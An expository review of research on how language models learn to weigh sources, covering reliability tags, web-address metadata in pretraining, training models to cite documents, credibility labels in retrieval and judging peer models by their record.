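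The order of the words also mattered. The standard order was tag, alias, name. A longer version, in which the tag was followed by "According to many texts, xyz refers to Cleopatra," also worked. When the alias came after the name, Pythia did very badly whatever the tag. This fits the reversal curse, the finding that models trained on "A is B" often fail to learn "B is A". When the tag came at the end, there was no difference between the tags on the naming question and only a weak one on the ordinary questions.

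The weak effect of a final tag makes sense because Pythia reads from left to right. When it predicts the name, it hasn't yet reached a tag that comes afterwards, so what it learns from that prediction can't depend on the tag. News stories often put the source last, as in "The two drugs interact, a cardiologist said". If the result carries over to ordinary prose, such sentences would be a poor way to teach a model how much to learn from cardiologists.

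Among Pythia models, the effect first became noticeable at 1 billion weights and was stronger in larger models. Krasheninnikov and colleagues expected this, because a model can detect that a definition is wrong only if it has already learned, for instance, that Socrates didn't live in the UK. They also found the effect in Llama 2 7B and the larger GPT-Neo models. The results were much less convincing for T5-3B, which has a different architecture. Its accuracy pattern suggested the effect in one dataset, but in another, about films, books and other creative works, the effect seemed absent under two-stage training.

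The effect also appears without pretraining on ordinary text. A tiny Pythia model trained from scratch showed a weak effect with aliases for numbers, and an image-recognition network trained on patterns of handwritten digits showed a large effect when it had enough patterns to learn from. These results make it more plausible that implicit meta-learning is a general property of neural networks, but all of these datasets are artificial. The language models tested had at most 7 billion weights, so the results don't establish how strong the effect is in today's much larger models.

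### How ordinary training could produce it

Krasheninnikov and colleagues consider two explanations, which could both be true. One concerns gradients. For any document, the gradient is the direction in which a small change to the weights would raise the model's loss fastest, and training moves the weights the opposite way. Let g(definition) be the gradient for a definition and g(question) the gradient for a question about the same alias. A small training step of size η on the definition then has roughly this effect on the question:

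change in loss on the question ≈ −η × g(definition) · g(question)

The dot is the inner product, which is large when both gradients are long and point the same way. In that case, learning the definition also helps the model answer the question. If the gradients are at right angles, the model can memorise "qwe is Curie" without getting better at saying what qwe did for a living.

According to the gradient alignment hypothesis, the first stage leaves the model with weights that make this inner product larger for the reliable tag. The researchers tested this before the second stage, when Pythia had not yet trained on any of the new definitions. The gradients for the reliable tag's definitions were more closely aligned with those for the matching questions, and their inner products were larger. So the model was already set up to learn more from definitions with this tag.

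It is less clear why training would produce this alignment. Models usually train on small batches of documents, and earlier work suggests that this favours weights for which different documents have similar gradients. If so, larger batches should weaken the effect, and they did. It nearly disappeared when Pythia processed almost the whole dataset at every step. But larger batches also lowered Pythia's overall accuracy, so this evidence is ambiguous.

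The other explanation is selective retrieval. Pythia might store definitions with different tags in slightly different ways, and learn in the first stage to look up only those with the reliable tag. New definitions with that tag would be stored the same way, so the model would use them more.

To test this, the researchers trained probes on Pythia's internal activity while it processed a question about an alias. With the standard word order, the probes couldn't detect which tag had introduced the alias, or even whether the alias had a definition. The model therefore seems unlikely to answer by recalling the source and using the definition only if that source is reliable. When the tag came between the alias and the name, the probes succeeded, though the model may not use the information. The researchers think a modified version of the hypothesis remains plausible, in which the model retrieves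 definitions only from where it stores those with the reliable tag.

Models can retain other traces of how they learned something. *Fresh in memory* (2025) reports that after six stages of fine-tuning, a model's average activations for material from each stage lay along a straight line in the order of training. The model could also use this information directly. A simple probe can therefore sometimes recover part of a fact's training history, which makes the failure to recover Pythia's tags more informative.

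If models generally lose track of the source in this way, any trust they place in a source would have to affect how they learn its claims. A model would have to take account of the speaker and the subject together when it trained on the physician's claims about the antibiotic and the house. It couldn't absorb both claims and later discount the legal one based on who made it.

### From codes to recognisable sources

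A random code is useful in an experiment because the model can't have already learned to trust or distrust it. Real documents signal their reliability through names, institutions and style. Slocum and colleagues tested whether such signals have the effect that Krasheninnikov and colleagues found, and famous people and institutions made no clear difference.

Replacing technical language with everyday language somewhat reduced the model's belief in the false claims. The drop was clearest in a test that presented the model with highly technical text. The rewriting also made the documents more generic, so the loss of technical authority may not have caused the drop. Belief depended much more on whether the documents agreed with each other and stated the false claim directly.

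These results are compatible with implicit meta-learning because all the documents supported the same false account, so no institution had a better record than another.

A smaller experiment by Krasheninnikov and colleagues suggests that familiar words may influence a model less than tags it learned in fine-tuning. They skipped the first stage and replaced the tags with "is" and "is not", which Pythia presumably understood from pretraining. The model was better at naming the people in the "is" statements than those in the "is not" statements, but no better at answering questions about their lives.

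### Two tags that are right about different things

Neither of the 2023 experiments could have detected whether models learn which subjects a source is competent on. Berglund and colleagues chose at random which source was right about each chatbot, and all their questions were about chatbots. Each of Krasheninnikov and colleagues' tags was as reliable on queens as on scientists. A model that kept a single trust score for each source would have passed both tests. The agents-and-operators experiment did vary accuracy by operator, but it measured a transformer's predictions of what agents would write, not how much the transformer learned from them. Guan varied the subject of the claim but supplied the informant's record in the prompt, so that experiment didn't test what models learn in training either.

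A suitable test could reuse Krasheninnikov and colleagues' materials, with famous people as one topic and creative works as the other. Tag A would mark only correct definitions of people and only incorrect definitions of works, and tag B would do the reverse. With equal numbers of definitions for each combination of tag and topic, half of each tag's definitions would be correct. The second stage would use each tag to define new people and new works, all correctly and without questions.

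A model with one trust score per tag should treat tags A and B the same, while a model that learned trust by topic would do better with A on questions about people and with B on questions about works. The accuracies in the table are invented.

| New definitions in stage 2 | One trust score per tag | Topic-specific trust |
|---|---|---|
| People, tag A | 35% | 40% |
| People, tag B | 35% | 30% |
| Works, tag A | 25% | 22% |
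| Works, tag B | 25% | 28% |

A single figure captures the difference between the two columns:

crossover = (A − B on people) − (A − B on works)

This difference is zero for the model with one score per tag. For the model with topic-specific trust, it is (40 − 30) − (22 − 28), or 16 percentage points. The subtraction removes any difference in difficulty between the topics and any advantage that one tag has on both topics.

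A positive crossover wouldn't rule out a single trust score. Suppose A beat B by 10 points on questions about people and by 4 on questions about works. The crossover would be 6 points, but a single trust score could produce it if tags had less influence on answers about works. This is realistic, since Krasheninnikov and colleagues found a smaller effect on ordinary questions about works than on those about people. To rule out a single score, A has to beat B on one topic and lose to B on the other.

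Their experiment with tags that were each right half the time would make a good control. The errors in that experiment followed no pattern, and Pythia treated the tags alike. The crossed tags would also be right half the time on average, so if Pythia favored different tags on different topics, it must have learned something about the topics.

A failure would be harder to interpret. Neither the tag nor the topic alone predicts whether a definition is true, so the model has to learn the combination, which is harder than learning that one tag is reliable and the other isn't. It would also have to learn the topic from the name it was trying to predict, because the tag and alias don't reveal it. Stating the topic at the start of each definition might help, as might an easier version in which each tag was always right on its own topic and right half the time on the other. Both tags would still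 have the same average accuracy, 75 per cent, and topic-specific trust would still produce a crossover.

Even a clear crossover would not show how the model had grouped questions into subjects. People and films are easy to tell apart, whereas a physician's competence covers thousands of related questions and has no sharp boundary. A stricter version could give one tag a good record on antibiotics and heart drugs and a poor one on leases and employment contracts, then test how the model treats the tag's definitions of new terms from anaesthetics and wills. To pass, the model would have to treat the tag as reliable on medicine and unreliable on law, even in areas where the tag had no record.

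### Giving the model a table of expertise

Ghiasvand, Beliaev and colleagues (2026) came closer to this test in *REALM*, but they built the distinction into the training method. They fine-tuned a model on labels from several annotators, the people who supply example answers, some of whom make many more mistakes than others. Without being given the correct labels, their method learns a table with a row for each annotator and a column for each task, like the opening table of physicians and lawyers.

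The method treats each label as a mixture of the model's own prediction and a random guess. If β is the annotator's expertise on the task, K the number of possible answers and p the probability that the model gives to an answer, then:

P(annotator chooses the answer) = β × p + (1 − β) / K

Training adjusts the model and the values of β together. A careful annotator's labels follow patterns that the model can learn from the questions, so β rises. A careless annotator's labels remain hard to predict, so β falls. The formula also determines how much each label teaches the model. Compared with ordinary training, it multiplies the label's effect on the model's weights by

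β × p / (β × p + (1 − β) / K)

When the model has no preference among the answers, p equals 1/K and this weight is β. A label from an annotator with β of 0.9 then counts nine times as much as one from an annotator with β of 0.1.

For the version with several tasks, Ghiasvand and colleagues simulated three annotators whose accuracy varied across three sets of multiple-choice questions, two on science and one of riddles. They fine-tuned three sizes of Flan-T5, an open model from Google. Their method beat ordinary fine-tuning in every comparison. When only one annotator was reliable on each task and errors were spread evenly over the wrong answers, the largest model answered 61.4 per cent of questions correctly with their method, compared with 54.9 per cent with ordinary fine-tuning and 64.8 per cent when trained on the true answers.

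With a single task, the researchers could compare the learned values of β with the annotators' real accuracy. On one set of science questions, annotators who were right 90, 10 and 10 per cent of the time received values of 0.84, 0.02 and 0.02. The estimates were much worse on questions with only two options, where an annotator who was right 90 per cent of the time received 0.28. The method also worked with real crowd workers who judged whether Wikipedia comments were personal attacks, raising a medium-sized model's accuracy from 84.7 to 92.4 per cent with one label per comment. However, the researchers had picked the best and worst workers for this test, which measured their reliability on only one task.

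The experiment with several tasks shows that a model can benefit from tracking competence task by task when its training method includes a table for storing it. It doesn't show that ordinary training would produce such a table. The method received each annotator's identity and each task's name, while the ordinary fine-tuning in the comparison had no information about who supplied which label. Ordinary fine-tuning with the annotator's name written into every example would be closer to the physician's case, but Ghiasvand and colleagues did not include that comparison.

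## What naming the source does during pretraining

Adding the source to every training example is easy in pretraining, because most of the text comes from web crawls that record each page's address. Developers usually discard the addresses before training. Several research groups have kept them, and their models often learned faster. These experiments involve real publishers, so they are closer to the physician's case than fine-tuning on random tags is. But nearly all of them measure how much a model learns, and very few of the results bear on which sources' claims it treats as true.

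Keskar, McCann and colleagues (2019), in *CTRL*, tried an early version of the idea to gain more control over what a model writes. They trained a model with 1.63 billion weights on Wikipedia, Amazon reviews, Reddit forums and other collections, and started each stretch of text with a code for its collection. Given the opening "My neighbor is", the model wrote a complaint about a jerk under the code for relationships and an account of a threatened lawsuit over a swimming pool under the code for legal questions. For one collection of web pages, the researchers also included each page's address. The model learned how the parts of an address relate to the text that follows, so users could steer it with invented addresses that specified a subject or even a date.

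A marker can also affect how much a model remembers. Allen-Zhu and Li (2024), in *Physics of Language Models*, trained models on invented biographies with details such as birth date, university and employer. One eighth of the training text described people who each appeared 100 times. The rest, which they call junk, described people from a pool of 100 million, each of whom appeared too rarely for the model to learn much about them. The junk reduced what the model stored about the recurring people by as much as a factor of 20. When the researchers put a special token at the start of every biography of a recurring person, the reduction was only a factor of 2.

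The model received no explanation of the token. Allen-Zhu and Li compare it to adding "wikipedia.org" to every Wikipedia paragraph, and suggest that a model could learn on its own which sites are rich in knowledge. But the token marked text that was worth memorising because it would come up again. The junk wasn't false, and junk about a small group of people, repeated many times, did no harm even without the token.

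### Training with real web addresses

Gao, Wettig and colleagues (2025) applied the idea to ordinary web text in *Metadata Conditioning Accelerates Language Model Pre-training*. For the first 90 per cent of training, each document began with a line such as "URL: en.wikipedia.org", followed by a blank line and the text. For the last 10 per cent, the documents came without this line. The researchers call this method MeCo, short for "metadata conditioning then cooldown", where metadata means information about a document, such as its source, date or topic.

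The model never had to predict the address. Its loss covered only the document:

loss = − sum over the document's tokens of log P(token | address, earlier tokens)

The address still affects training, because the model uses it to predict every token that follows. It provides information at the start that the model would otherwise have to infer from the writing, as in the earlier drug question. The model would have to predict the address itself without any of the page's text. In early trials, Gao and colleagues found that including the address in the loss slightly lowered the model's benchmark scores.

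At least one large model uses a variant of this method. Huang, Li and colleagues (*Step 3.5 Flash*, 2026) trained a model with 196 billion weights on text labelled with its content type, language, domain and source. They counted the labels in the loss for roughly the first 3.8 trillion tokens, then stopped counting them, assuming the model had learned to use them. They don't compare it with a model trained without labels, so its benchmark scores aren't evidence for or against the method.

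MeCo needs its final phase because users rarely supply an address. A model that had seen addresses throughout training averaged 50.3 per cent on ten benchmarks when the questions came without them, compared with 55.7 per cent for a model trained in the ordinary way. On a common-sense test, it scored 37.2 per cent against 64.8. Leaving the address off a tenth of the training documents raised the average to 56.4 per cent when those documents were spread evenly through training, and to 56.7 when they came at the end. A final phase twice as long worked about equally well.

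The model that averaged 56.7 per cent had 1.6 billion weights and was trained on 160 billion tokens. Ordinary training needed 240 billion tokens to reach the same average, so adding the addresses cut the data needed by a third. The gains at the other three model sizes were smaller, from 0.2 to 0.6 percentage points. The 1.6-billion-weight model gained 5.2 points on one set of science questions but scored lower than the ordinary model on three of the ten benchmarks. It was no better than the ordinary model at predicting unseen text.

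One variant replaced each site's name with a random string, such as "7dsjuj3a-olp0". The average was again 56.7 per cent, so the gain didn't depend on what the names meant. In another, a second model read each document and wrote a short label for it, such as "technology leader biography". These labels did almost as well, at 56.6 per cent, although they didn't identify the source. Keeping only the last part of the address, such as "org", gave a smaller gain. Gao and colleagues conclude that the labels help mainly by grouping documents by source or topic.

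They suggest that grouping might help in two ways. The model may learn which groups are useful and prioritise them, which would resemble trust, or it may simply organise its knowledge better without any notion of quality. The results with random strings don't show which explanation is right, because a model can learn during training how reliable the text marked by a meaningless string is, as it did with the tags in the fine-tuning experiments. The topic labels are more informative, because if labels that name no source produce nearly the whole gain, the gain is weak evidence that the model has judged its sources.

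### Which labels help

Fan, Sabolčec and Jaggi (2025), in *URLs Help, Topics Guide*, trained a model with 1.5 billion weights on 100 billion tokens from educational web pages. They compared three kinds of label: the page's full address, a score for its educational value, and its topic and format, for example "health" and "knowledge article". They left a tenth of the documents unlabelled throughout training instead of ending with a phase without labels.

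The model trained with addresses needed 60 billion tokens to match the ordinary model's performance at 100 billion. Quality scores and topic labels did not reduce the number of tokens needed, and adding either to the address cancelled its benefit. The address helped only when five worked examples came before each test question. Without the examples, the model trained with addresses averaged 46.9 per cent and the ordinary one 46.7. Fan and colleagues also failed to reproduce MeCo's gain, possibly because they used different data, models and test software.

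These results suggested that a page's source matters in training. They were only weak evidence that its quality doesn't, because the dataset included only pages with quality scores of 3, 4 or 5, so the score carried little information. Later the same year, *Beyond URLs* (Fan, Hashemi and colleagues, 2025) tested finer labels, including a two-digit version of the quality score and free-form topics written by another model. It also tested putting each label after the text instead of before it. The table shows the average accuracy on nine benchmarks.

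| Label | Before the text | After the text |
|---|---|---|
| None | 46.7% | 46.7% |
| Full web address | 47.7% | 46.8% |
| Quality score, three levels | 46.6% | 47.1% |
| Quality score, two digits | 47.3% | 46.8% |
| Topic and format, 576 combinations | 46.7% | 46.7% |
| Topic and format, free wording | 47.3% | 47.3% |

Both finer labels helped when they came before the text. With the two-digit quality score, the model matched ordinary training after 60 billion tokens, as it did with addresses, so the reduction in training tokens doesn't depend on naming the source.

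A full address also contains more than the source. The address of Wikipedia's article on metadata, for example, names the site and then the subject. The model averaged 47.2 per cent when given only the site, 46.9 when given only the rest of the address, and 47.7 when given the full address. Part of the benefit of naming the source this way therefore seems to come from naming the subject.

A label at the end must work differently because, like the final tag in Krasheninnikov and colleagues' experiment, it comes too late to help the model predict the text. Here the researchers included the label in the loss, so the model had to learn to infer a document's topic, quality or address from its text. The best of these labels reduced the tokens needed by about 20 per cent. An address at the end hardly improved benchmark results, although practice in recognising sources might help a model judge unsigned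 claims.

Fan and colleagues also used probes to test whether the models in *Beyond URLs* represented a document's topic, its educational quality and which of 13 authors had written a Guardian article. The ordinary model did worst on all three. Addresses were among the most helpful labels for both authorship and quality. A model trained with addresses therefore seems to carry more information about who is writing and how good the page is, both of which it would need to judge sources. But "quality" here means educational value, as estimated by a classifier trained on another model's ratings, so a clear and well-organised page could score highly and still be wrong.

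The model could learn something about quality even without labels. When the researchers put the same five blank tokens before every document, the average rose to 47.1 per cent. The model's attention to these tokens came to differ between good and poor documents, but not clearly between topics.

### What a model loses when training supplies the source

Real text has too many hidden properties for researchers to check what a model infers about all of them. In *When Does Metadata Conditioning (NOT) Work for Language Model Pre-Training?*, Higuchi, Nishikawa and colleagues (2025) used artificial sentences. Each sentence was a string of symbols that followed one of 32 grammars, and each grammar resulted from five choices between two sets of rules. One model trained without labels. For the others, half of the training sentences began with labels that revealed one, three or all five of the choices,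 depending on the model.

In the test, the researchers gave each model the beginnings of sentences, without any labels, and counted how often it completed them grammatically.

| Choices revealed in training | After 5 symbols | After 10 | After 25 | After 50 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 81% | 83% | 82% | 83% |
| One | 80% | 82% | 88% | 86% |
| Three | 7% | 88% | 88% | 86% |
| All five | 0% | 74% | 83% | 82% |

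Models trained with three or five labels failed almost completely when the prompt had only five symbols. With longer prompts, models trained with one or three labels did better than those trained with none, while training with all five brought no clear gain. Probes for the grammar showed a similar pattern. They did no better than chance on the three- and five-label models after five symbols, but most of the gap had closed by 50 or 100 symbols.

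The explanation that Higuchi and colleagues offer resembles the earlier formula for predicting text by an unknown speaker. Here the unknown is the label:

P(continuation | prompt) = sum over labels of P(label | prompt) × P(continuation | label, prompt)

When a label in the training text identifies the grammar, the model gets less practice at guessing the grammar and learns more about what each one allows. In the test, it has to guess the grammar and then apply what it learned about it. A long prompt makes the grammar easy to guess, so the model can benefit from that knowledge. After a short prompt, the model guesses poorly and can't make good use of it.

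This account is probably incomplete. A model that is worse at guessing the grammar after five symbols should also be worse at predicting the next symbol, but the models' losses were almost identical at every position the researchers reported, including the one after five symbols.

The pattern fits the finding that addresses helped only when five worked examples came before the question. If real text behaves like these grammars, a model trained with addresses might be good at recognising the kind of source behind a long medical article but bad at recognising it from a single sentence about an antibiotic. It would then have trouble judging the short, unsigned claims that users often paste into a chatbot.

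### Steering a model with an address

Users can also put a web address in front of a question. Gao and colleagues chose a suitable address for each benchmark, usually an invented one such as "factquizmaster.com", and didn't try alternatives. The MeCo model's average score rose from 56.7 to 57.2 per cent, while the ordinary model's score barely changed.

The choice of address mattered more in a separate test without worked examples. On commonsense questions, the MeCo model scored 60.9 per cent with the address of Fact Monster, a trivia site, 54.7 per cent without an address, and 53.6 per cent with the address of 4chan, a forum known for offensive posts. The model may have learned which site is more reliable in general. But a trivia site also contains many short questions with correct answers, so the comparison can't rule out that the address only led the model to expect that kind of text.

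Fan and colleagues used a stronger form of steering in *URLs Help, Topics Guide*. Before a model chooses a word, it gives every candidate a score. The researchers calculated these scores with and without the address, then exaggerated the difference:

new score = score without address + γ × (score with address − score without address)

At γ = 0 the address has no effect, and at γ = 1 it has its ordinary effect. The researchers mostly used 1.5. They gave the model 50 health prompts with the address of Medical Xpress, a medical news site, and 50 history prompts with the address of the encyclopedia Britannica, and had it continue each one. GPT-4o graded the continuations from 1 to 10 on a combination of coherence, correctness, reasonableness and relevance.

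| Address | Health prompts | History prompts |
|---|---|---|
| None | 8.19 | 5.70 |
| Medical Xpress | 8.70 | not tested |
| Britannica | not tested | 6.73 |

Of these experiments, this one came closest to testing whether an address helps more in its own field, but it didn't try either address on the other's field, so Medical Xpress might have improved the history answers just as much. The grades also don't separate correctness from fluency or relevance. A model trained without addresses improved even more on history, from 4.88 to 6.45, when the researchers steered it with Britannica's address, so the benefit doesn't depend on having seen addresses in training.

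A source's web address can influence what the model writes about topics outside that source's field. When the researchers gave the model the Medical Xpress address and the words "Paris is known for", it wrote about 150 years of medical excellence and credited the city with discovering insulin and the X-ray, neither of which was discovered there. When they steered the model towards a personal blog about fashion and beauty at γ = 4, it wrote that Julius Caesar was assassinated because "he wore too much jewelry".

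In both cases, the label changed the subject, and the facts changed with it. The model was imitating such a site, so these examples don't show whether it would trust one.

### Whether the models trust some sites more

Of these experiments, only those by Gao and colleagues measured truthfulness separately, using TruthfulQA, a benchmark of popular misconceptions. The table shows the scores for models trained on the same web corpus and prompted without an address.

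| Number of weights | Ordinary training | MeCo |
|---|---|---|
| 600 million | 39.2% | 37.9% |
| 1.6 billion | 35.2% | 38.5% |
| 3 billion | 38.1% | 36.4% |
| 8 billion | 35.2% | 35.0% |

Addresses raised the score for the model with 1.6 billion weights, lowered it at two other sizes and made almost no difference at the largest. The gain at 1.6 billion may be real, because the score at that size also rose on two other web corpora, by 7.5 and 2.2 points. However, each figure comes from a single training run.

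Even a consistent gain on TruthfulQA would be hard to interpret. At this scale, a higher score may partly mean that a model has learned fewer popular misconceptions because it has learned less overall, or that it is worse at recalling what it has learned. The ordinary 1.6-billion-weight model's TruthfulQA score fell from 39.1 to 35.2 per cent during training, while its average on all ten benchmarks rose. The model trained with addresses throughout had the worst overall average but scored 41.0 per cent on TruthfulQA, better than MeCo.

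Adding the invented address "factcheckfun.com" to the TruthfulQA questions raised the MeCo model's score by 1.6 points. It raised the ordinary model's score by 1.9 points, even though that model had never trained with addresses in front of its documents, so the small improvement can't be a result of MeCo.

None of the other experiments tested whether a model gives more weight to a medical site's claims about medicine than to its claims about law. Allen-Zhu and Li tested recall of invented biographies, in which no two sources disagreed. *Beyond URLs* used benchmarks of knowledge, reasoning and language, and the grammar experiments tested whether sentences followed the rules.

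MeCo's final phase would make such a test possible, because the finished model answers without being given an address. During the phase with addresses, researchers could add documents in which a medical site and a legal site disagree about an invented drug and about an invented rule of contract law. After the final phase, they would ask about the drug and the rule without naming either site. As with the crossed tags proposed earlier, the model would show topic-specific trust if it gave the medical site's answer about the drug and the legal site's answer about the rule. Because the questions name no source, the test would measure what the model had internalised, not how well it imitates a website.

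Even if a model passed, web addresses would be a crude way to teach it about people. An address identifies the publisher, so a newspaper's interviews with a cardiologist and a homeopath carry the same label. Specialist sites also publish mostly in their own field. Stack Overflow, a forum for programmers, is the second most common site in the main corpus that Gao and colleagues used. It presumably contains very little about medicine, so a model can learn from it how programmers talk about code but almost nothing about how often they are wrong about drugs.

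## Training models to cite and grade their sources

Most models trained with web addresses never had to remember an address or judge the site behind it. Researchers have trained other models to name the document that supports an answer, to use labels that grade each document's credibility, or to infer from past answers which speaker to trust. A model that could do all three might treat the physician's two claims differently if its grades varied by subject.

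### Remembering which document a fact came from

In *Source-Aware Training Enables Knowledge Attribution in Language Models*, Khalifa, Wadden and colleagues (2024) taught TinyLlama, an open model with 1.1 billion weights, to cite its own training documents. They wrote 100,000 short documents, each mixing facts about two to four invented people. Each document had a code made from the first letters of those people's surnames, such as "bro-goo-aus-joh", and each fact appeared in only one document. The model trained on all the documents, then practised answering questions about half of them and giving the right code. The test used questions about the other half.

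When the code appeared only once, at the start or end of a document, the model usually failed to cite the right document in the test. With the code at the end, the model learns to predict it from the whole document, but a question supplies only one fact. Repeating the code after every sentence worked much better. The model then answered 88.8 per cent of the questions correctly, and its first choice of code for those answers was right 47.3 per cent of the time. Repeating the code also lengthened the training text by about 80 per cent and made the model worse at predicting ordinary text. A single code at the end was enough if the model recited the rest of the document before citing it.

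The model also needed several copies of each document, each with the sentences in a different order. Copying a fact into several different documents improved the answers but not the citations. Shuffling keeps a fact with its own code while changing the text around it, so the model presumably learns to connect the fact directly to the code.

In the earlier experiment with random tags, probes couldn't recover which tag had introduced an alias. Khalifa and colleagues' result suggests that models don't have to lose information about sources, since training can reward them for retaining it. A model that retains this information could learn both of the physician's claims and discount the legal one later.

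In *Cite Pretrain*, Huang, Chen and colleagues (2026) moved from invented biographies to Wikipedia articles, web pages and scientific papers, along with some invented documents that no model could have seen. They identified documents by title instead of by code and compared two ways of training Qwen2.5 models. In passive indexing, each stretch of text ends with its document's title. Active indexing adds practice questions that another model writes from the documents. Some are about the contents of a named document, so the model practises recalling facts from a source. Others require an answer that combines several documents and cites each one, so the model also practises recalling the source of a fact.

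The table shows what share of the 7-billion-weight model's citations were correct. For Wikipedia and web pages, a citation counted as correct if the document supported the claim. For the other two, it had to name the document the question was based on.

| Documents | Passive indexing | Active indexing | GPT-4.1 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Wikipedia | 24.1% | 30.9% | 23.0% |
| Web pages | 8.9% | 29.3% | 0.0% |
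| Scientific papers | 2.4% | 32.6% | 0.0% |
| Invented documents | 2.4% | 24.4% | not tested |

GPT-4.1, a 2025 model from OpenAI, had none of this training. It gave much better answers than Qwen2.5 but could rarely name their sources. The comparison is a little unfair to GPT-4.1, which had to produce titles unaided, while the Qwen2.5 models were restricted to titles in the collection. Without active indexing, citations were most accurate on Wikipedia, probably because models have already learned many of its titles and a title is often the name of the subject.

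A further test on the invented documents suggests why the practice questions matter. After passive indexing, the model named the right title 27.0 per cent of the time when given the whole document, and 7.8 per cent of the time when given only a question and its own answer. More passes over the same text raised the first figure to 74.6 per cent but lowered the second to 6.0. With active indexing, the figures were 95.2 and 54.2 per cent. Repetition had taught the model to complete a familiar text with its title, which is little help in citing sources for answers. Paraphrasing the facts helped, but less than combining paraphrases with citation practice. Citations were still improving when the added text reached 16 times the length of the original.

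The model also did more than guess plausible titles. On average, 207 of the 6,822 titles resembled the question and answer more closely than the correct title did. About 40 per cent of the citations were right even where the title was a poor clue.

A correct citation in these experiments means that the document supports the answer, whether or not the document is true. It also doesn't prove that the model learned the fact from that document, since real facts usually appear in many documents. Neither experiment scored models on choosing between documents that disagreed. Khalifa and colleagues suggest saving money by training models to cite only sources already known to be reliable, such as Wikipedia, but then the developers have to decide which sources are reliable.

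### Answering with a credibility label

Many chatbots look up documents before they answer, a method called retrieval-augmented generation. Developers can grade each document before the model reads it. In *Not All Contexts Are Equal*, Pan, Cao and colleagues (2024) labelled documents as high, medium or low credibility and fine-tuned Llama 2 and Mistral models to use the labels. In the fine-tuning data, the labels came from the search system's estimate of how well each document matched the question. GPT-3.5 explained the correct answers by referring to these labels, and the models learned to produce similar explanations.

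For their tests, Pan and colleagues used a broader rule:

credibility = the lower of (relevance, reduced for age) and (reliability of the source)

Only a relevant, recent document from a reliable source could therefore earn a high label. But only one of the seven test sets, a news quiz, took reliability into account. The quiz counted real news articles as reliable and fake ones, written by language models for the experiment, as unreliable. The label thus identified the fake articles for the model and did not depend on a publisher's past accuracy.

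With three fake articles for every real one, an ordinary Mistral 7B model answered 20.4 per cent of the four-option questions correctly without labels and 31.5 per cent with them. Pan and colleagues' fine-tuned version reached 61.3 per cent. Fine-tuning helped the model act on the labels, but the model still got more than a third of the questions wrong even with accurate labels.

Inaccurate labels lowered the model's scores. On three other sets of questions, Pan and colleagues replaced the search system's labels with perfect ones, which marked passages containing the evidence as high and all others as low. This raised the average score of their 7-billion-weight Llama model by 14.4 percentage points. On MuSiQue, a set of multi-step questions with many distracting passages, the score rose from 34.0 to 62.6 per cent. Because these labels graded relevance, the result shows how much a trained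 model depends on its labels, but not how well it copes with a wrong judgement about a source.

In *Multi-Channel Mitigation of Source-Trust Shortcuts in Fact-Checking RL Agents*, Su, Yang and Zhang (2026) tested that by deliberately mislabelling sources. The models read a claim and some evidence, then decided whether the evidence supported the claim, refuted it or was not enough to tell. Each piece of evidence had a trust label based on Media Bias/Fact Check ratings, a handmade list of about 150 websites, and rules about web address endings. The researchers swapped the high and low labels but left the evidence and site names unchanged. On a set of real-world claims, the swap changed 7.6 per cent of confident verdicts from Qwen3-4B, 10.5 per cent from Qwen3-8B and 20.3 per cent from Veri-R1, an existing claim-checking model.

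Su and colleagues count all these changes as mistakes. In their view, the text should decide the verdict, and the labels should affect only the model's confidence and whether it asks for more evidence. This standard makes sense for evidence that readers can assess for themselves, but less so for testimony. When a listener has only the speaker's word to go on, a lower label can be a good reason to switch from "supported" to "not enough evidence". Most of the changes were to or from "not enough evidence". The other 13 to 40 per cent, depending on the model, went from "supported" to "refuted" or the reverse, and many of these are hard to defend on any view.

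Further training can make a model more dependent on labels. Su and colleagues trained Qwen3-8B with reinforcement learning, mainly rewarding correct verdicts. The reward did not depend on the labels, but the share of verdicts that changed after a label swap rose from 10.5 to 15.0 per cent. They then showed models each claim with both the original and the swapped labels, and rewarded them for giving the same verdict both times. In four of six settings, this reduced the changes in the 4-billion-weight model by 7 to 35 per cent, but it had no detectable effect on the larger model. This method protects a model from wrong labels by teaching it to disregard labels in its verdict, so the model may benefit less when the labels are right.

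A model may not use a source's reliability properly even when the prompt states it as a number. In *How Much Do You Trust A Dog?* (2026), Gemma and Qwen models moved towards a predictor's answer to a multiple-choice question even when the prompt gave the predictor's accuracy as 25 per cent, which was chance level, or as 0 per cent, which should have counted against the answer.

Other methods change how a system produces or applies the grades. *CrAM* (2024) reduces a model's attention to documents with low scores, and outperformed a fine-tuned model without any fine-tuning. *CrEst* (Adila, Zhang and colleagues, 2025) scores each document without human grading, by how closely its content resembles that of the others. This raised Mistral 7B's accuracy on one set of questions from 43.0 to 50.0 per cent. Each score applies to one document on one question, so it doesn't average a source's record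 over different subjects. But the score measures agreement, and Adila and colleagues acknowledge that it can fail when most of the documents are unreliable in similar ways.

*Retrieval-Augmented Generation with Estimation of Source Reliability* (2024) gives each source a single weight and chooses the answer by weighted vote. Under this system, the physician and the contract lawyer in the opening table would have equal weight on both the antibiotic question and the house question.

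### Judging speakers by their record

In *Epistemic Context Learning*, Zhou, Song and colleagues (2026) had models work out the grades themselves. In the main experiments, a model read a log of five past questions with answers from four peers, which were other language models given names such as Jack and Mary. It then read what the peers said about a new question and had to answer it. The log didn't mark which past answers were right, so the model had to judge them from its own knowledge.

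In early trials with two peers, models that read everything at once made little use of the log. Zhou and colleagues trained them to give correct final answers, then swapped the reliable and unreliable peers on the last question. A model that relied on the log should have scored much lower after the swap. In the trials where Qwen2.5-3B could read the peers' reasoning, its score on coding questions rose from 86.5 to 89.2 per cent.

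Their method therefore has two steps. First, the model sees only the log and writes a profile of its peers, which in one version ends by naming the most trustworthy peer. Then it answers the new question using the profile and the peers' current answers, without the log. Reinforcement learning rewards the model separately for naming the right peer and for giving the right final answer. Prompts that ask a model to rate a source before answering have a similar structure, but this method also rewards accurate ratings during training.

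Hiding the new question during the first step was important. When Zhou and colleagues gave both rewards to a model that could see everything at once, its accuracy on mathematics fell from 73.0 to 62.2 per cent. It had learned to identify the trustworthy peer from clues in the current answers.

Zhou and colleagues report that a 4-billion-parameter Qwen3 model using this method can outperform a 30-billion-parameter one that sees only the peers' current answers. The table shows results for tests in which one peer was always right and the other three argued for wrong answers. MMLU-Pro is a harder version of MMLU, and GPQA consists of graduate-level science questions.

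| Questions | What peers supplied | 4B with profiles | 30B without profiles | 30B with profiles |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| MMLU-Pro | Answers | 82.2% | 75.6% | 83.3% |
| MMLU-Pro | Answers and reasoning | 90.0% | 81.1% | 92.2% |
| GPQA | Answers | 67.5% | 70.0% | 80.0% |
| GPQA | Answers and reasoning | 70.0% | 65.0% | 77.5% |

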